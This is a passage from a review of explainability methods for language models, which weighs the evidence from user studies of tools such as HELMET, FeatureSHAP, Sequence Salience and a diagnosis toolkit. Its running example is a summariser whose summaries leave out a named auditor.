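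Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it. The researchers judged that in 86 per cent of responses, participants either applied an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. The charts gave them no evidence about which explanation was faithful, so they had little other basis for choosing. But the result suggests that practitioners may rely on SHAP's reputation to settle disagreements when they should test the explanations.

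Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the methods define importance differently. That is reasonable when the question is only how important a word is. But a practitioner diagnosing a model can ask a more precise question, such as whether the model would change its answer without the word, and an experiment can then show which explanation is misleading.

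### Which rankings hold

Few rankings hold across these studies, but some hold within one setting. Gradient length did well on BERT for all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, and attention was consistently poor at finding the answer word in the context study. The clearest pattern across studies is that long inputs make explanations less accurate, as both the shortcut study and the context study found.

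Most other rankings reverse when the model or the task changes. Gradient methods swap ranks between BERT and the LSTM. Attention scored high on comprehensiveness for BERT classifiers but was little help in identifying which passage a text generator had used. Integrated Gradients was poor at identifying that passage but fairly good at locating the answer word within it.

These results don't show that SHAP finds the true cause more often than other methods do. The two studies with a known cause didn't test SHAP, and the studies that did test it instead measured the effect of removing words, agreement with people, usefulness to a second model, and agreement with other methods. LIME has better support, at least for classifiers, because it found most of the planted tokens in both networks.

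### What the benchmarks mean for summaries and translations

Benchmarks that use labels are weak evidence about which method to use on a summary or a translation. In these benchmarks, the methods explain one decision, usually about a short text, and the best method can change with the network. The context study tests methods on text generators, but only on explaining the first token of a short answer. Its models were also fairly small, and the researchers expect that larger models, or models trained to follow instructions, may use context differently.

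A summary sentence may combine several passages, so it may have no single right source. Sun and colleagues suggest splitting long outputs into sentences and matching each one to a passage that supports it, using a language model or a tool that checks whether one text implies another. This would make a larger benchmark possible, but the matched passage isn't necessarily the one that caused the model to write the sentence.

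The closest evidence for these tasks comes from the ContextCite and PECoRe studies described earlier, but in neither is the true cause of the model's output known. ContextCite's test on news summaries is essentially a comprehensiveness test that removes sentences instead of words, and PECoRe's test on human-marked translations mainly measures plausibility.

A team can compare explanation methods on its own summariser by planting a detail whose source is known. For example, it could invent an unusual name for the auditor and put it in only one paragraph of each of 50 reports. Whenever the name appears in a summary, that paragraph must be the source, so the team can count how often each method ranks it first. This requires no training and tests the methods on the model the team uses.

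Omissions are harder to test in this way. The team could adapt the planted shortcut by fine-tuning a copy of the summariser on examples whose summaries ignore any paragraph containing a special marker. After confirming that the copy had learned the rule, the team could compare its actual summary with one that covers the ignored paragraph. They could then check whether each method highlights the marker as the reason for the omission. A method that fails even with this obvious cause is unlikely to explain why the original model leaves out Lindt.

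## How did practitioners rate the methods when they tried them on generated text?

A method that can find a planted cause can still go unused if the people who build text systems don't understand its output or know what to do with it. Nelen studied this problem at the scientific publisher Elsevier between October 2023 and July 2024. Nelen first interviewed data scientists about their work, then had data scientists at Elsevier try three explanation methods on generated text.

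### Why six data scientists didn't use explanations

The six interviewees came from three teams and had at least two years' experience. They used language models mostly for long-established tasks, such as classifying documents, summarising them and extracting names. They often preferred closed models, which usually performed better and took less effort to set up. None used explanation methods with language models. Some had used SHAP or similar scores with older types of model, for instance to present results to stakeholders, but they seemed to accept that language models are opaque.

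None of the interviewees mentioned inspecting a model as a goal. They wanted to build prototypes quickly, choose between models and improve accuracy. They spent a lot of time on errors, and several found it hard to decide what to do after analysing them. Closed models gave no information about how they reached their answers. Automatic scores were a poor guide to the quality of generated text, so the interviewees asked subject experts for feedback. An expert can point out that a summary omits the auditor, but the data scientist still has to work out whether to change the prompt, the model or the data. Van der Maden and colleagues found much the same difficulty among product builders about a year later.

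The people interviewed for Nelen's thesis gave several reasons for not using explanation methods. Some didn't know the current methods and couldn't keep up with the research. Several saw no good use for the methods and doubted that explanations would fully solve their main problems. The interviewees also treated explainability as secondary to measures of accuracy, cost or customer satisfaction. One said that stakeholders weren't really asking for it and that everyone seemed to accept opaque models "as long as the performance is good". Nelen doesn't report how many people gave each reason.

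The interviewees were more positive when they imagined having better explanations. Two hoped to see which parts of a prompt mattered most, and others thought explanations might help them investigate failures or assess a model's strengths and weaknesses. This is weak evidence of demand, since few people would say a better explanation had no possible use.

### Three methods in one tool

Nelen then built HELMET, the Human-Evaluated large Language Model Explainability Tool, which offers three kinds of explanation for the same output. The first shows uncertainty by colouring each generated token green, orange or red according to its probability, and the user can change the thresholds. The second is token attribution, which uses gradient times input. When the user points at a generated token, HELMET colours the earlier tokens according to their scores. The third is Yin and Neubig's contrastive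 method, for which the user types a token the model might have written instead.

The interviews influenced this choice. Nelen included token attribution to help with prompts, which the interviewees found difficult because a small change in wording could produce a very different output. Contrastive explanations address why a model wrote one thing and not another, a question that had come up several times in the interviews. Nelen left out attention maps because of doubts about their faithfulness, and chains of thought because they can contradict the model's answer.

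Data scientists run the model from their usual Python notebook, and HELMET saves each prompt, output and group of settings. A separate web page displays the explanations and lets the user compare two runs side by side. HELMET works only with open models, and the largest in the study had seven billion weights.

### How nine data scientists rated them

Nine data scientists from three teams evaluated HELMET. They ranged from an intern to a principal data scientist, and all had worked with language models. Each watched a video about the tool and then tried it with the researcher's guidance, in a session of about 25 minutes. They loaded a model, gave it prompts and explored the explanations.

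The participants had to judge whether the model was fair, using part of DecodingTrust, a trustworthiness benchmark. Nelen assumed that the explanations would highlight biased parts of the input. He acknowledges that the task was simpler than the participants' normal work and unrelated to it.

Participants then completed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale once for each method. The scale has eight statements, for example that the explanation has enough detail or is useful for the person's goals. Participants rate each one on five levels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Nelen presents the answers as bar charts and describes the overall pattern in words. The table summarises that description.

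| Method | Understanding the model | Level of detail | Judging accuracy | What participants asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Positive | Often too low | Relatively negative | Percentages, and one value for each sentence or output |
| Token attribution | Positive | Often too low | Relatively negative | The actual scores, grouped into larger units, without stop words |
| Contrastive | Positive | No common complaint | Relatively negative | Comparisons for later tokens, and suggested alternatives |

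Participants liked uncertainty as a guide to when to trust the model. Relying on it is risky, because HELMET would colour a confident error green. One participant wanted to know what problem the uncertainty display was meant to solve.

According to Nelen, token attribution seemed to match how participants thought about the model. One participant said it helped identify which parts of a question influenced the answer, and another thought it could help with prompts. Nelen concludes that it had the most potential of the three methods. Participants still found the scores incomplete, because they had to interpret a separate set of colours for every generated token.

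Contrastive explanations had a more basic problem, because HELMET could compute them only for the first token of the output, and participants often wanted to ask about a later one. For the Lindt summary, a participant could only have asked why the model chose its first word rather than another, but a summary can begin the same way whether or not it later names her. Satisfaction scores for this method were somewhat lower, and Nelen suggests this limitation as a possible reason. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how useful a full version would be.

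Practitioners rated all three methods well for understanding, but the ratings measured only whether they felt they understood the model, and nobody tested whether they did. Yin and Neubig did test this in a separate study, where contrastive explanations improved graduate students' guesses about GPT-2 by only a few percentage points.

### A convenient tool with limited explanations

Participants were more enthusiastic about HELMET as software. They liked having the charts on a web page, which kept their notebooks tidy and made it easier to show results to colleagues who don't program. The thesis gives inconsistent figures for this part of the evaluation. It reports in one place that all the participants thought the tool would fit easily into their work, and in another that 78 per cent did. It also reports that 78 per cent found the tool helpful for troubleshooting and prompts, but elsewhere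 that eight out of nine found it helpful for analysing errors.

In a separate questionnaire, participants gave the tool good usability scores overall, after Nelen excluded one person whose answers contradicted each other. It scored well for attractiveness and efficiency but less well for ease of learning, which participants also complained about during the sessions. Opinions on explanation methods in general were mixed. Some participants had become more aware of what the methods could do, while others were not convinced that the tool would help them much.

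Nelen concludes that HELMET suited the data scientists' workflow and helped them understand the model, but that the explanations did not give them what they needed to improve its accuracy or act on an error analysis. The eight people who found the tool helpful for analysing errors were rating the whole tool, including its saved runs and side-by-side comparisons. Those features could be useful even if the coloured tokens added nothing.

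The negative part of this conclusion is plausible but rests on opinions. Nobody tried to repair a model during the evaluation, so the study couldn't measure whether the explanations would have helped. Accuracy is also a demanding criterion for these methods, because none of them checks an output against the facts. Counting a summariser's errors is a better way to find out how often it is wrong. The thesis is also inconsistent about usefulness. It reports that token attribution "was proven to be useful" for users' goals, then concludes that the usefulness of the explanations remains to be proven.

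Participants knew about the thesis and worked for the same company as its author, who acknowledges that they may have tried to give the desired answers. This would probably have raised the ratings, so the poor scores for judging accuracy deserve more weight than the good scores for understanding.

The evaluation can't support the thesis's further conclusion that faithfulness was not an important requirement for users. The questionnaire had no statement about faithfulness, and participants had no way to tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, experts considering how to improve a model rated faithfulness above every other quality.

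### Attribution for larger pieces of a prompt

HELMET's users wanted scores for units larger than a token. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FeatureSHAP, which provides such scores for models that write code from a description or briefly describe existing code. FeatureSHAP first divides the input into meaningful pieces. For a written request, another language model marks off the separate requirements without changing their wording. For code, a parser splits the input into the first line, which names the function, and the individual main statements.

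FeatureSHAP then removes different combinations of pieces, has the model generate a new output each time, and measures how similar the result is to the original output. This similarity is the score that it divides among the pieces using Shapley values:

v(S) = similarity(output from the pieces in S, original output).

Suppose a request has two pieces, "find the files that contain this word" and "ignore capital letters". The similarity is 1 with both pieces, 0.9 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second and 0.2 with neither. The first piece adds 0.7 and the second adds 0.1, whichever comes first. Scaled to total 100 per cent, their scores are 87.5 and 12.5 per cent. These scores measure each piece's share of the influence, but not whether it improved the output.

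FeatureSHAP needs only text access, so it works with closed models. Grouping tokens into pieces also makes the calculation manageable. An input of 200 tokens might have eight pieces and therefore 2⁸ = 256 combinations. If generating and comparing 256 outputs would take too long, FeatureSHAP can sample from the combinations.

Vitale and colleagues point out that a score near zero can mean either that the model ignored a requirement or that it met the requirement without needing to be told. The developer can find out which by checking the output. If FeatureSHAP gave paragraph eleven a score of zero for the Lindt summary, that would show the summary didn't depend on that paragraph. The practitioner already knows that Lindt is missing, so the model probably ignored the paragraph, but the score would not show why.

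To test FeatureSHAP, the researchers inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt, such as one about zebras finding their way through caves, and kept only the cases in which the output stayed exactly the same. FeatureSHAP gave these sentences average importance scores of 0.010 to 0.049, depending on the model and task, while random scoring gave them 0.161 to 0.194. The researchers then inserted pieces from other prompts instead and compared FeatureSHAP with GPT-5-mini, which estimated the importance of each piece by reading the prompt and output. FeatureSHAP gave the inserted pieces a lower average score than GPT-5-mini in five of the eight comparisons and a higher one in three.

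This is a fairly easy test for a method that removes text and compares outputs. The test uses only examples where removing the inserted sentence from the full prompt doesn't change the output, so the method can go wrong only when it also removes other pieces. The test also doesn't show that the pieces with high scores are the right ones.

### How 37 people judged six examples

Vitale and colleagues also surveyed 37 people they describe as practitioners, recruited from their own academic network. Eighteen were doctoral students, eight were master's students and seven worked in industry. All were familiar with programming tools based on language models, but that does not mean they had built or maintained a text system.

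Each participant judged six examples, three of code generation and three of code summarisation. For each task, the researchers chose one shorter, one medium and one longer input and produced the outputs with GPT-4.1-nano. Participants saw the input, the output and FeatureSHAP's scores, shown as percentages and as highlighting of different strengths. In one example, the model summarised a function that creates a computing instance and waits for the operation to finish. The function's first line scored 45.53 per cent, and a line that stored the operation's name scored zero.

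Participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for "faithfulness" and usefulness. The median for both was 4 in both tasks, and most ratings were between 3 and 5. The median for usefulness was below 4 only on the second example in each task, and the median for faithfulness was 3 on the second code-generation example.

The survey's faithfulness ratings are closer to ratings of plausibility. The survey asked participants whether the most strongly highlighted parts were also the most important to the model's output. They could judge this only from their own reading of the code, since they had no other evidence of what the model had used. The paper acknowledges that its assessment depends on participants' perceptions rather than on known explanations of the model's behaviour.

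In their comments, some participants described using the highlighting to check whether the model had dealt with every requirement. One saw that the model had emphasized the regular expression (a pattern for searching text) less than other parts of the request, and said this would help in rewriting the prompt. Another worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but overlooked the others. That mistake would be especially likely for someone looking for an omission, because the missing content may correspond to the least highlighted part of the input.

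According to the abstract, FeatureSHAP helps practitioners "make more informed decisions", but survey participants judged only whether the highlighting would help them accept, change or reject an output. They didn't revise a prompt or look for a fault, and they didn't see a rival method or a version without highlighting. The ratings therefore show that participants liked these six explanations, but not that they would prefer FeatureSHAP to token scores or do better work with it.

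### Debugging a prompt

Neither study let people use an explanation to repair a prompt. A tool from Google is designed mainly for this, though the evidence for it is worked examples rather than ratings. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a web page where a developer selects part of an output and sees which earlier text influenced it. The developer can group the influence scores by word, sentence, line or paragraph, edit the prompt, and see a new output and heat map. "Salience" is another word for attribution, and the tool uses two fast gradient methods, gradient length and gradient times input. It requires access to the model's weights and supports open models such as Gemma and Llama 2.

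In the paper's main example, a developer is building a feature that recommends dishes, using a prompt with three worked examples. A customer likes cheese but can't eat eggs, yet the model recommends quiche Lorraine as "worth trying". The developer selects this recommendation and groups the scores by sentence. The heat map highlights a line in one of the worked examples, correctly noting that onion soup contains onions, which the customer dislikes. The next line recommends the soup anyway, probably because of a copying mistake. The developer corrects the example and runs the prompt again.

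The heat map highlighted other text more strongly than the faulty line, but it drew the developer's attention to the line above, and the developer found the mistake by reading on. In a prompt with three short examples, a careful reader might have found it without any scores. The heat map would help more in a prompt with 50 examples, which takes much longer to reread.

The developer then adds two principles to the prompt, one of which asks for clear advice about dietary restrictions. The new answer is "Not suitable for you", and the heat map shows that this principle and the model's own analysis of the dish had about equal influence on it. This is consistent with the principle having worked. The developer could test it more directly by removing only that principle and rerunning the prompt.

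Another case shows why the new output matters more than the new heat map. A model chose the right numbers for a math problem but miscalculated the answer. The scores were spread evenly over earlier answers in the prompt, so the developer suspected that some calculation notes were distracting the model and removed them. The scores then concentrated on the relevant numbers, as the developer had hoped, but the answer was still wrong. The developer concluded that the model was bad at arithmetic and might need a calculator.

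Grouping scores can also mislead, because the tool adds up the scores of all the tokens in a passage, which favours long passages when the scores are positive. For instance, a 30-token paragraph with 0.02 per token gets 0.60, while a four-token instruction with 0.10 per token gets 0.40. Tenney and colleagues say this didn't seem to be a major problem in their examples. A practitioner who suspects this bias can switch back to the token view or divide each total by the number of tokens.

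### What made an explanation worth using

HELMET's users wanted exact percentages and a single value for a whole sentence or output. They seem to have wanted fewer units with more precise information about each one, which is roughly what FeatureSHAP provides. Boyle and colleagues' experts also preferred explanations whose units a person had chosen. A single level of grouping may not be enough, since one participant in the FeatureSHAP survey suggested starting with an overview and then exploring finer details. Letting users change the grouping, as Google's tool does, would suit both needs.

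Some requests for readability would make an explanation less useful for diagnosis. An average uncertainty for each sentence is easier to read than a row of coloured tokens, but it can hide a single name with very high uncertainty. Removing stop words, the common words that text software often ignores, would make a heat map less cluttered, but many stop-word lists include "not", which can be the word that a model has handled wrongly. A safer design would hide these details by default and let the user restore them.

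HELMET's users liked naming an alternative because it matched a question they already had. They also wanted the tool to suggest alternatives, perhaps from the model's most probable tokens. This would work well when the model has chosen the wrong word from a few likely ones. It would help less with the Lindt omission, because the most probable alternatives at any point in the summary may have nothing to do with her. In Google's tool, the practitioner can supply a whole missing sentence and see which parts of the report would make the model more likely to write it. The result is not fully contrastive, though, because the tool doesn't subtract the scores for what the model actually wrote.

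The explanations differed most clearly in whether practitioners could tell from them what to do next. The recommendation example led to a line that the developer could correct, and a participant in the FeatureSHAP survey saw which part of a prompt to rewrite. A red token in HELMET shows that the model was unsure, but not whether to change the prompt, supply more information or use another model. One HELMET user suggested adding a passage in which a language model interprets the explanation and gives advice. That could make the next step clearer, but the advice would be another hypothesis for the practitioner to test.

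## How do practitioners combine methods during a diagnosis?

A single explanation is rarely enough to establish why a model keeps failing, so practitioners have to combine several kinds of evidence. Beekman described a method for this in his April 2026 master's thesis. He also built a toolkit around the method and studied eight practitioners using the toolkit on models that summarise or simplify text.

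### Symptoms, signs and failure patterns

Beekman borrows his terms from medicine. A symptom is a fault someone can see by reading the input and output. A sign is evidence that usually appears only when the practitioner applies a probe, such as an attribution method or a reworded prompt. A failure pattern is a hypothesis about why certain symptoms and signs keep occurring together.

| Term | Examples from the thesis | The Lindt case |
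|---|---|---|
| Symptom | The model repeats itself, ignores an instruction or gives a vague answer. | The summary omits Lindt. |
| Sign | The output changes when the input is reworded, or attribution scores fall on irrelevant words. | Scores concentrate on the opening paragraphs. |
| Failure pattern | The model relies on a shortcut, ignores relevant input or reasons inconsistently. | The summariser favours whatever comes first. |

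The boundary between symptoms and signs isn't sharp. Beekman counts a statement that contradicts the source document as a sign, though a careful reader could spot the contradiction without any tool.

In the framework, the same symptom can have different causes. A model that ignores an instruction may be overlooking part of the prompt or reasoning inconsistently. Beekman suggests investigating by rewording the instruction, reordering a list of instructions or adding distracting text. Practitioners can start at any stage and return to an earlier one as the evidence changes.

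Beekman also separates what a model "should know", which is what the task requires, from what it "really knows", which is what tests show it relies on. Writing down the requirement first can prevent a needless investigation into why a three-sentence summary omits the auditor's name, because the team may decide that a summary that short needn't include it.

If the team decides that the summary should say who signed the false accounts, the model may have left this out because it lacks the necessary ability, has the ability but fails to use it here, or relies on a cue that it shouldn't. The practitioner could start by giving the model the report and asking who signed the accounts. A correct answer would suggest that the fault lies in how the model chooses what to include in a summary.

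### Testing a suspected position shortcut

Beekman's main example is the summariser described earlier, which omits names and has attribution scores concentrated on the opening sentences. In his terms, the omission is the symptom, the concentration of scores is the sign, and the suspected failure pattern is a position shortcut.

The thesis's claim that the model "demonstrably" relies on position at this stage is too strong, because a model that judges content well could produce the same scores.

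Besides moving paragraph eleven, the practitioner could put an unimportant paragraph first, perhaps one about the company's office furniture. A summariser that relies heavily on position would probably include the furniture in its summary, while one that selects by content should leave it out.

Two causes can also work together. Suppose the practitioner takes 100 reports, puts the key paragraph in two different positions and asks for summaries of two different lengths. The omission rates might be:

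| Position of the key paragraph | Three-sentence summary | Six-sentence summary |
|---|---|---|
| Near the end | 65% | 20% |
| At the top | 15% | 10% |

Moving the paragraph cuts omissions by 50 percentage points in the short summaries but by 10 in the longer ones. The model therefore drops late material mainly when the summary has to be short. A practitioner who tested only position might have retrained the model, even though asking for longer summaries would have prevented most of the omissions.

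The practitioner should also check that the omissions belong to one pattern. *ProbeLLM* groups failures by the input, the model's output and the verdict on that output, so each group reflects how the model failed as well as what the documents were about. For the summariser, this might separate summaries that leave out the auditor from those that name the wrong one.

These tests all assume that the whole report reached the model. Beekman's framework focuses on faults in the model itself, which may not be the most common kind. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examines 705 failures reported by users of open-source language models and attributes the main reliability problems to configuration, deployment and the software environment rather than to flaws in the models. Users may be more likely to report a crash than a missing name, so the result may not apply to poor summaries. But reading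 the application's log is quick enough to do first.

### The toolkit and the study

The toolkit has 13 methods and 17 metrics. Only three of the methods (SHAP, Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP) attribute an output to parts of its input. Most of the others are standard test sets, for example on negation or on whether a model refuses harmless requests. Three of the test sets cover document retrieval, which Beekman dropped from the study because he ran out of time.

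Users can compare runs side by side, attach tags and notes, and export reports. Beekman also tried to include CC-SHAP, the faithfulness test that compares the attribution scores for an answer with those for its explanation. He couldn't get it to work because it depends on a modified version of SHAP that nobody actively maintains.

The eight participants were three machine-learning engineers, two doctoral candidates, a researcher, a data scientist and an applied scientist. Beekman recruited them through his supervisors' professional contacts and held the sessions between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants imagined they were building a search system for students. Four examined LongT5, which summarised scientific papers, and four examined Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which rewrote abstracts in plain language.

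Each session lasted about an hour, half of it spent using the toolkit. Participants had no training apart from an optional video. They thought aloud as they worked, and a facilitator prompted them if they fell silent. Afterwards they completed two questionnaires and compared the toolkit with their usual methods. Beekman hadn't planted a fault for them to find, so the study shows how people investigated but not whether they reached the right diagnosis.

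### The order in which they used evidence

In the general sequence the thesis describes, participants formed an idea of what a good output would be, ran the model, read some outputs and looked at the scores. Most did this before changing any settings or trying an explanation method. The table gives Beekman's counts. The thesis doesn't record which methods each participant opened or in what order.

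| Behaviour | Participants, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Stated what a good output should contain or avoid | 6 |
| Started with a baseline run | 7 |
| Described starting with a small sample and then expanding it | 5 |
| Checked the data for faults such as bad encoding | 3 |
| Described looking for differences between runs | 6 |
| Combined several kinds of evidence before reaching a conclusion | 8 |
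| Needed outside help to interpret a method or metric | 6 |
| Completed a full round of testing and revising a hypothesis | 0 |

A baseline run shows how the model behaves before anyone tries to improve it. The thesis's abstract says that practitioners "universally" began with one, but the results chapter reports that seven of the eight did. The eighth, a doctoral candidate with little evaluation experience, seemed unsure how to proceed. The setting encouraged starting with a baseline, since participants had an unfamiliar model, a ready-made dataset and only half an hour.

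Starting with baseline checks is sensible because they can find simple faults before anyone spends time interpreting a heat map. One participant planned to run ten examples to check that the setup worked, then change the prompt or data before running the full test set. Another looked for emojis and other odd characters that might disrupt the model.

Participants judged whether a change had helped mainly by comparing runs. One explained that small changes to a prompt can have large effects, so they would run a second version and compare the results. But such comparisons are unreliable when the samples are small. If a summariser omits an important person from 65 per cent of reports, two runs on different sets of ten reports could easily differ by two omissions even if the model hasn't changed. Using the same, larger set of reports for both runs would make the comparison more reliable.

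All eight participants combined evidence, but this didn't guarantee a sound conclusion. The data scientist examining the summariser looked at sample outputs, tests of language skills and SHAP scores, and concluded that the model understood meaning poorly and was close to guessing at random. The participant said SHAP had helped confirm that the model wasn't working well. SHAP can't confirm that, because it estimates which words influenced an output, not whether the output is good.

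A simpler possible cause is that the study used scientific papers, while the summariser, judging by its full name, was trained to summarise books. The thesis doesn't mention this mismatch. A practitioner could test this explanation by running a similar model trained on papers and comparing the summaries.

### What stopped them from going further

Six participants had to ask the facilitator, look up a definition or use a language model to understand a method or metric. Even when they learned what a score measured, they often didn't know what a bad score meant or what to do next. The "should know" and "really know" labels, which were meant to help people choose methods, confused all eight participants. One admitted they had "just clicked random stuff" when they had to make a choice in the toolkit.

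The toolkit also made some important tests awkward. One participant wanted to edit the data and run the model again, which meant uploading a new version of the dataset. Another wanted to change the prompt and rerun a single bad example, but the toolkit could only rerun everything. A practitioner needs these operations to move paragraph eleven and see whether Lindt appears.

All eight participants described plans for several rounds of testing, but none completed a full round. Beekman blames the toolkit's missing features more than the participants' abilities. He acknowledges that the short session and slow software are also likely causes. The toolkit ran one job at a time, and several people cancelled long jobs to save time for other work.

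The questionnaire scores fit this account. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants gave the toolkit 1.83 for overall attractiveness but 0.97 for clarity, which is below average for products rated with the same questionnaire. Their workload averaged 29.9 out of 100, with 43.8 for mental demand and 24.4 for frustration. Beekman suggests that frustration was low because participants saw the difficulty as part of diagnosis. They may also have felt little pressure because there was no particular fault to find.

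Participants were using Beekman's own tool, and he was also the main analyst of what they said. He acknowledges that he might have interpreted their actions as support for his framework, and says he looked for evidence against it. The participants' confusion over his labels is more convincing than their praise, because neither he nor they had a reason to exaggerate the confusion.

### Looking for bugs in an image classifier

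An earlier study from Delft did use known faults. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, asked 18 machine-learning practitioners to find out what was wrong with a model that recognised ten species of bird. The researchers had built faults into its training data. For example, every training photograph of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and none of the others did. The model learned to recognise the cactus, so it made mistakes on woodpeckers without one.

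The participants used a tool with two main types of explanation. Heat maps showed which parts of a photograph had influenced a prediction. Counts showed how often each feature, such as "cactus" or "red", accompanied each predicted species, based on crowd workers' descriptions of the highlighted areas. Participants could also look up how experts identify the birds and search for photographs with particular features.

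Balayn and colleagues gave one point for identifying a bug and a suitable correction, and half a point for the bug alone. The average score was 3.5 and the highest was seven. According to the abstract, two-thirds of participants identified bugs. However, the researchers discussed four failures with participants after letting them explore, so the scores partly reflect that help. The charts also leave out three experienced participants who found fewer than two bugs because they weren't interested in the features the model used. The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how many bugs people would have found by looking at the photographs alone.

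Some participants formed a hypothesis from a few heat maps and checked it against the overall counts, while others started with the counts and then checked heat maps. The two could reveal different things. The counts showed that the model generally associated red with pine grosbeaks. A heat map then helped explain why it had mistaken one American goldfinch for a grosbeak. The photograph was so bright that part of the bird looked red.

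Participants tended to start with visible errors and forget that a model could use the wrong feature to make a correct prediction. Someone diagnosing the summariser could make the same mistake by reading only the summaries that omit people. A summary may include the right person only because the report mentions that person first.

Some participants also settled on a cause too early. One decided from a few images that the model relied too much on colour for most species, then looked at more images to confirm this without asking which colours and species were affected. Combining methods does little to prevent such mistakes if people use each new result only to support what they already believe. Only two of the 18 participants asked how the tool produced its heat maps.

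### What may not carry over to text

Participants in the bird study had a much easier place to start, a table of the species the model confused. Clicking on an entry brought up the relevant photographs and explanations. A summariser has no such table, and when a name is missing from the summary, the practitioner has nothing in the output to click on.

Visual explanations are also quicker to check. Someone can spot the same cactus in 20 heat maps at a glance, but has to read 20 reports to see what their highlighted sentences have in common. All but one participant preferred visual explanations to textual ones. Crowd workers could describe passages of text too, but identifying "an auditor's confession" takes more judgement than identifying a cactus.

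Participants often proposed repairs to the training data or the categories, such as separating red male grosbeaks from yellow females. But a team that uses a hosted language model usually can't change the model's training data, and may have to change the prompt, the documents or the surrounding software instead.

The tendency to favour a first hypothesis is more likely to carry over to text models, because it concerns people rather than images. But the two Delft studies aren't fully independent evidence about how practitioners work. A supervisor of Beekman's thesis co-wrote the bird study, and Beekman partly based his distinction between what a model should know and what it really knows on that study.

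### Is the sequence worth more than the methods?

Beekman concludes that the value of diagnosis lies in the whole cycle of investigation rather than in any single method. He points out that participants found comparisons, notes and saved runs more useful than sophisticated explanation methods. HELMET's users had also been more enthusiastic about the software than about its explanations.

His study can't establish that conclusion. Nobody completed the cycle, and there were no known faults to measure success against. No group used the same methods without the comparison and note-taking features. Participants might have valued the methods more if they had understood them, or if more of the methods had suited summaries.

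The general idea is more plausible than the evidence from these eight people, but it needs a qualification. A series of tests is useful only if the results help the practitioner choose between possible causes. Suppose a position shortcut and a sensible choice of content seem equally likely. A heat map that concentrates on the opening might appear 90 per cent of the time with a shortcut and 80 per cent of the time without one. Seeing it raises the probability of a shortcut only slightly:

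0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%.

Now suppose that moving paragraph eleven to the top would make Lindt appear 90 per cent of the time with a shortcut and 10 per cent of the time without one. If she does appear, and the two results are otherwise independent, the probability rises to

(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 91%.

Without the heat map, the same test would have given 90 per cent. A second heat map from a similar method would add even less, because the two methods might make the same errors.

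An explanation can suggest which test to run even when it is only weak evidence for a cause. Someone who hadn't seen the cactus highlighted might not have thought to look for photographs of woodpeckers without a cactus.

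## Do the methods that people prefer help them find faults?

There is little evidence that they do. Researchers have measured four outcomes, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | People rate an explanation or choose between two. | The explanation may be wrong about the model. |
| Predicting | People guess the model's output with and without explanations. | They may predict a failure without knowing its cause. |
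| Finding | Researchers plant a fault and count who identifies it. | People might have found it without the explanation. |
| Repairing | People use explanations to change the data or model, and researchers test the new version. | The same change might have been possible without explanations. |

A practitioner might like a heat map of the Lindt report and use it to predict correctly that the next summary will omit a person named near the end. But they still wouldn't know whether the model favours the beginning of a report or the application cuts long reports short, and these faults need different fixes.

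Most of the experiments below date from 2020 and 2021 and used classifiers, so they are indirect evidence about current text generators.

### Which explanations people like

For *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues recruited 455 crowd workers to compare explanations of four classifiers. Each question showed an input, the classifier's label and two explanations, and workers chose the explanation they thought was better. The researchers collected 4,970 answers and reported how often workers chose each method when it was offered.

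Explanations that showed similar examples from the training data won 89.6 per cent of their comparisons on images, 70.9 per cent on audio and 84.8 per cent on heart recordings. On text, where the model labelled tweets as positive or negative, they won only 43.7 per cent, behind LIME at 70.4 per cent and SHAP at 59.9 per cent. Anchor, which looks for a few words that nearly guarantee the same prediction whenever they are present, won 25.8 per cent.

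Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest that LIME did well on tweets because its word labels matched people's intuitions and its display was easy to read. The researchers used a package's own display where it had one, so people may have partly preferred the layout. Training examples probably did worse because the nearest tweets sometimes seemed unrelated to the tweet being explained.

The study looked at crowd workers without knowledge of machine learning, rather than practitioners, and measured only their preferences. Participants did not have to predict what a model would do or find out what was wrong with it.

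People may dislike an explanation that would help them diagnose a model. The researchers note that a heat map might explain the label "airplane" by highlighting the sky, while people would rather see the airplane highlighted. If the model does rely on the sky, a practitioner needs the explanation that shows this. On tweets, LIME and Anchor sometimes gave positive or negative weight to neutral words such as "with". That could be an error in the explanation or a shortcut in the model, and deleting the word from several tweets would help to show which.

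The study's ranking also leaves out stability. Anchor's explanations, like LIME's, could change from one run to the next, but someone who sees only one version can't notice this.

### Predicting what the model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. They trained 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics and collected 2,166 answers. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

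In the first type of test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the second type, students saw an input and the model's prediction, then predicted the model's output for an edited version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one. The researchers included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions so that students couldn't do well just by giving the right label.

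The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. The table gives the results for film reviews. Students averaged 62.7 per cent before they saw any explanations.

| Method | Average rating | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +0.99 | ±9.58 |
| Combination of methods | 4.47 | +3.80 | ±11.09 |
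| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.68 | ±9.67 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.71 | ±9.43 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.93 | ±13.25 |

The prototype method compares an input with a typical example from the training data. The decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that ends with a different prediction.

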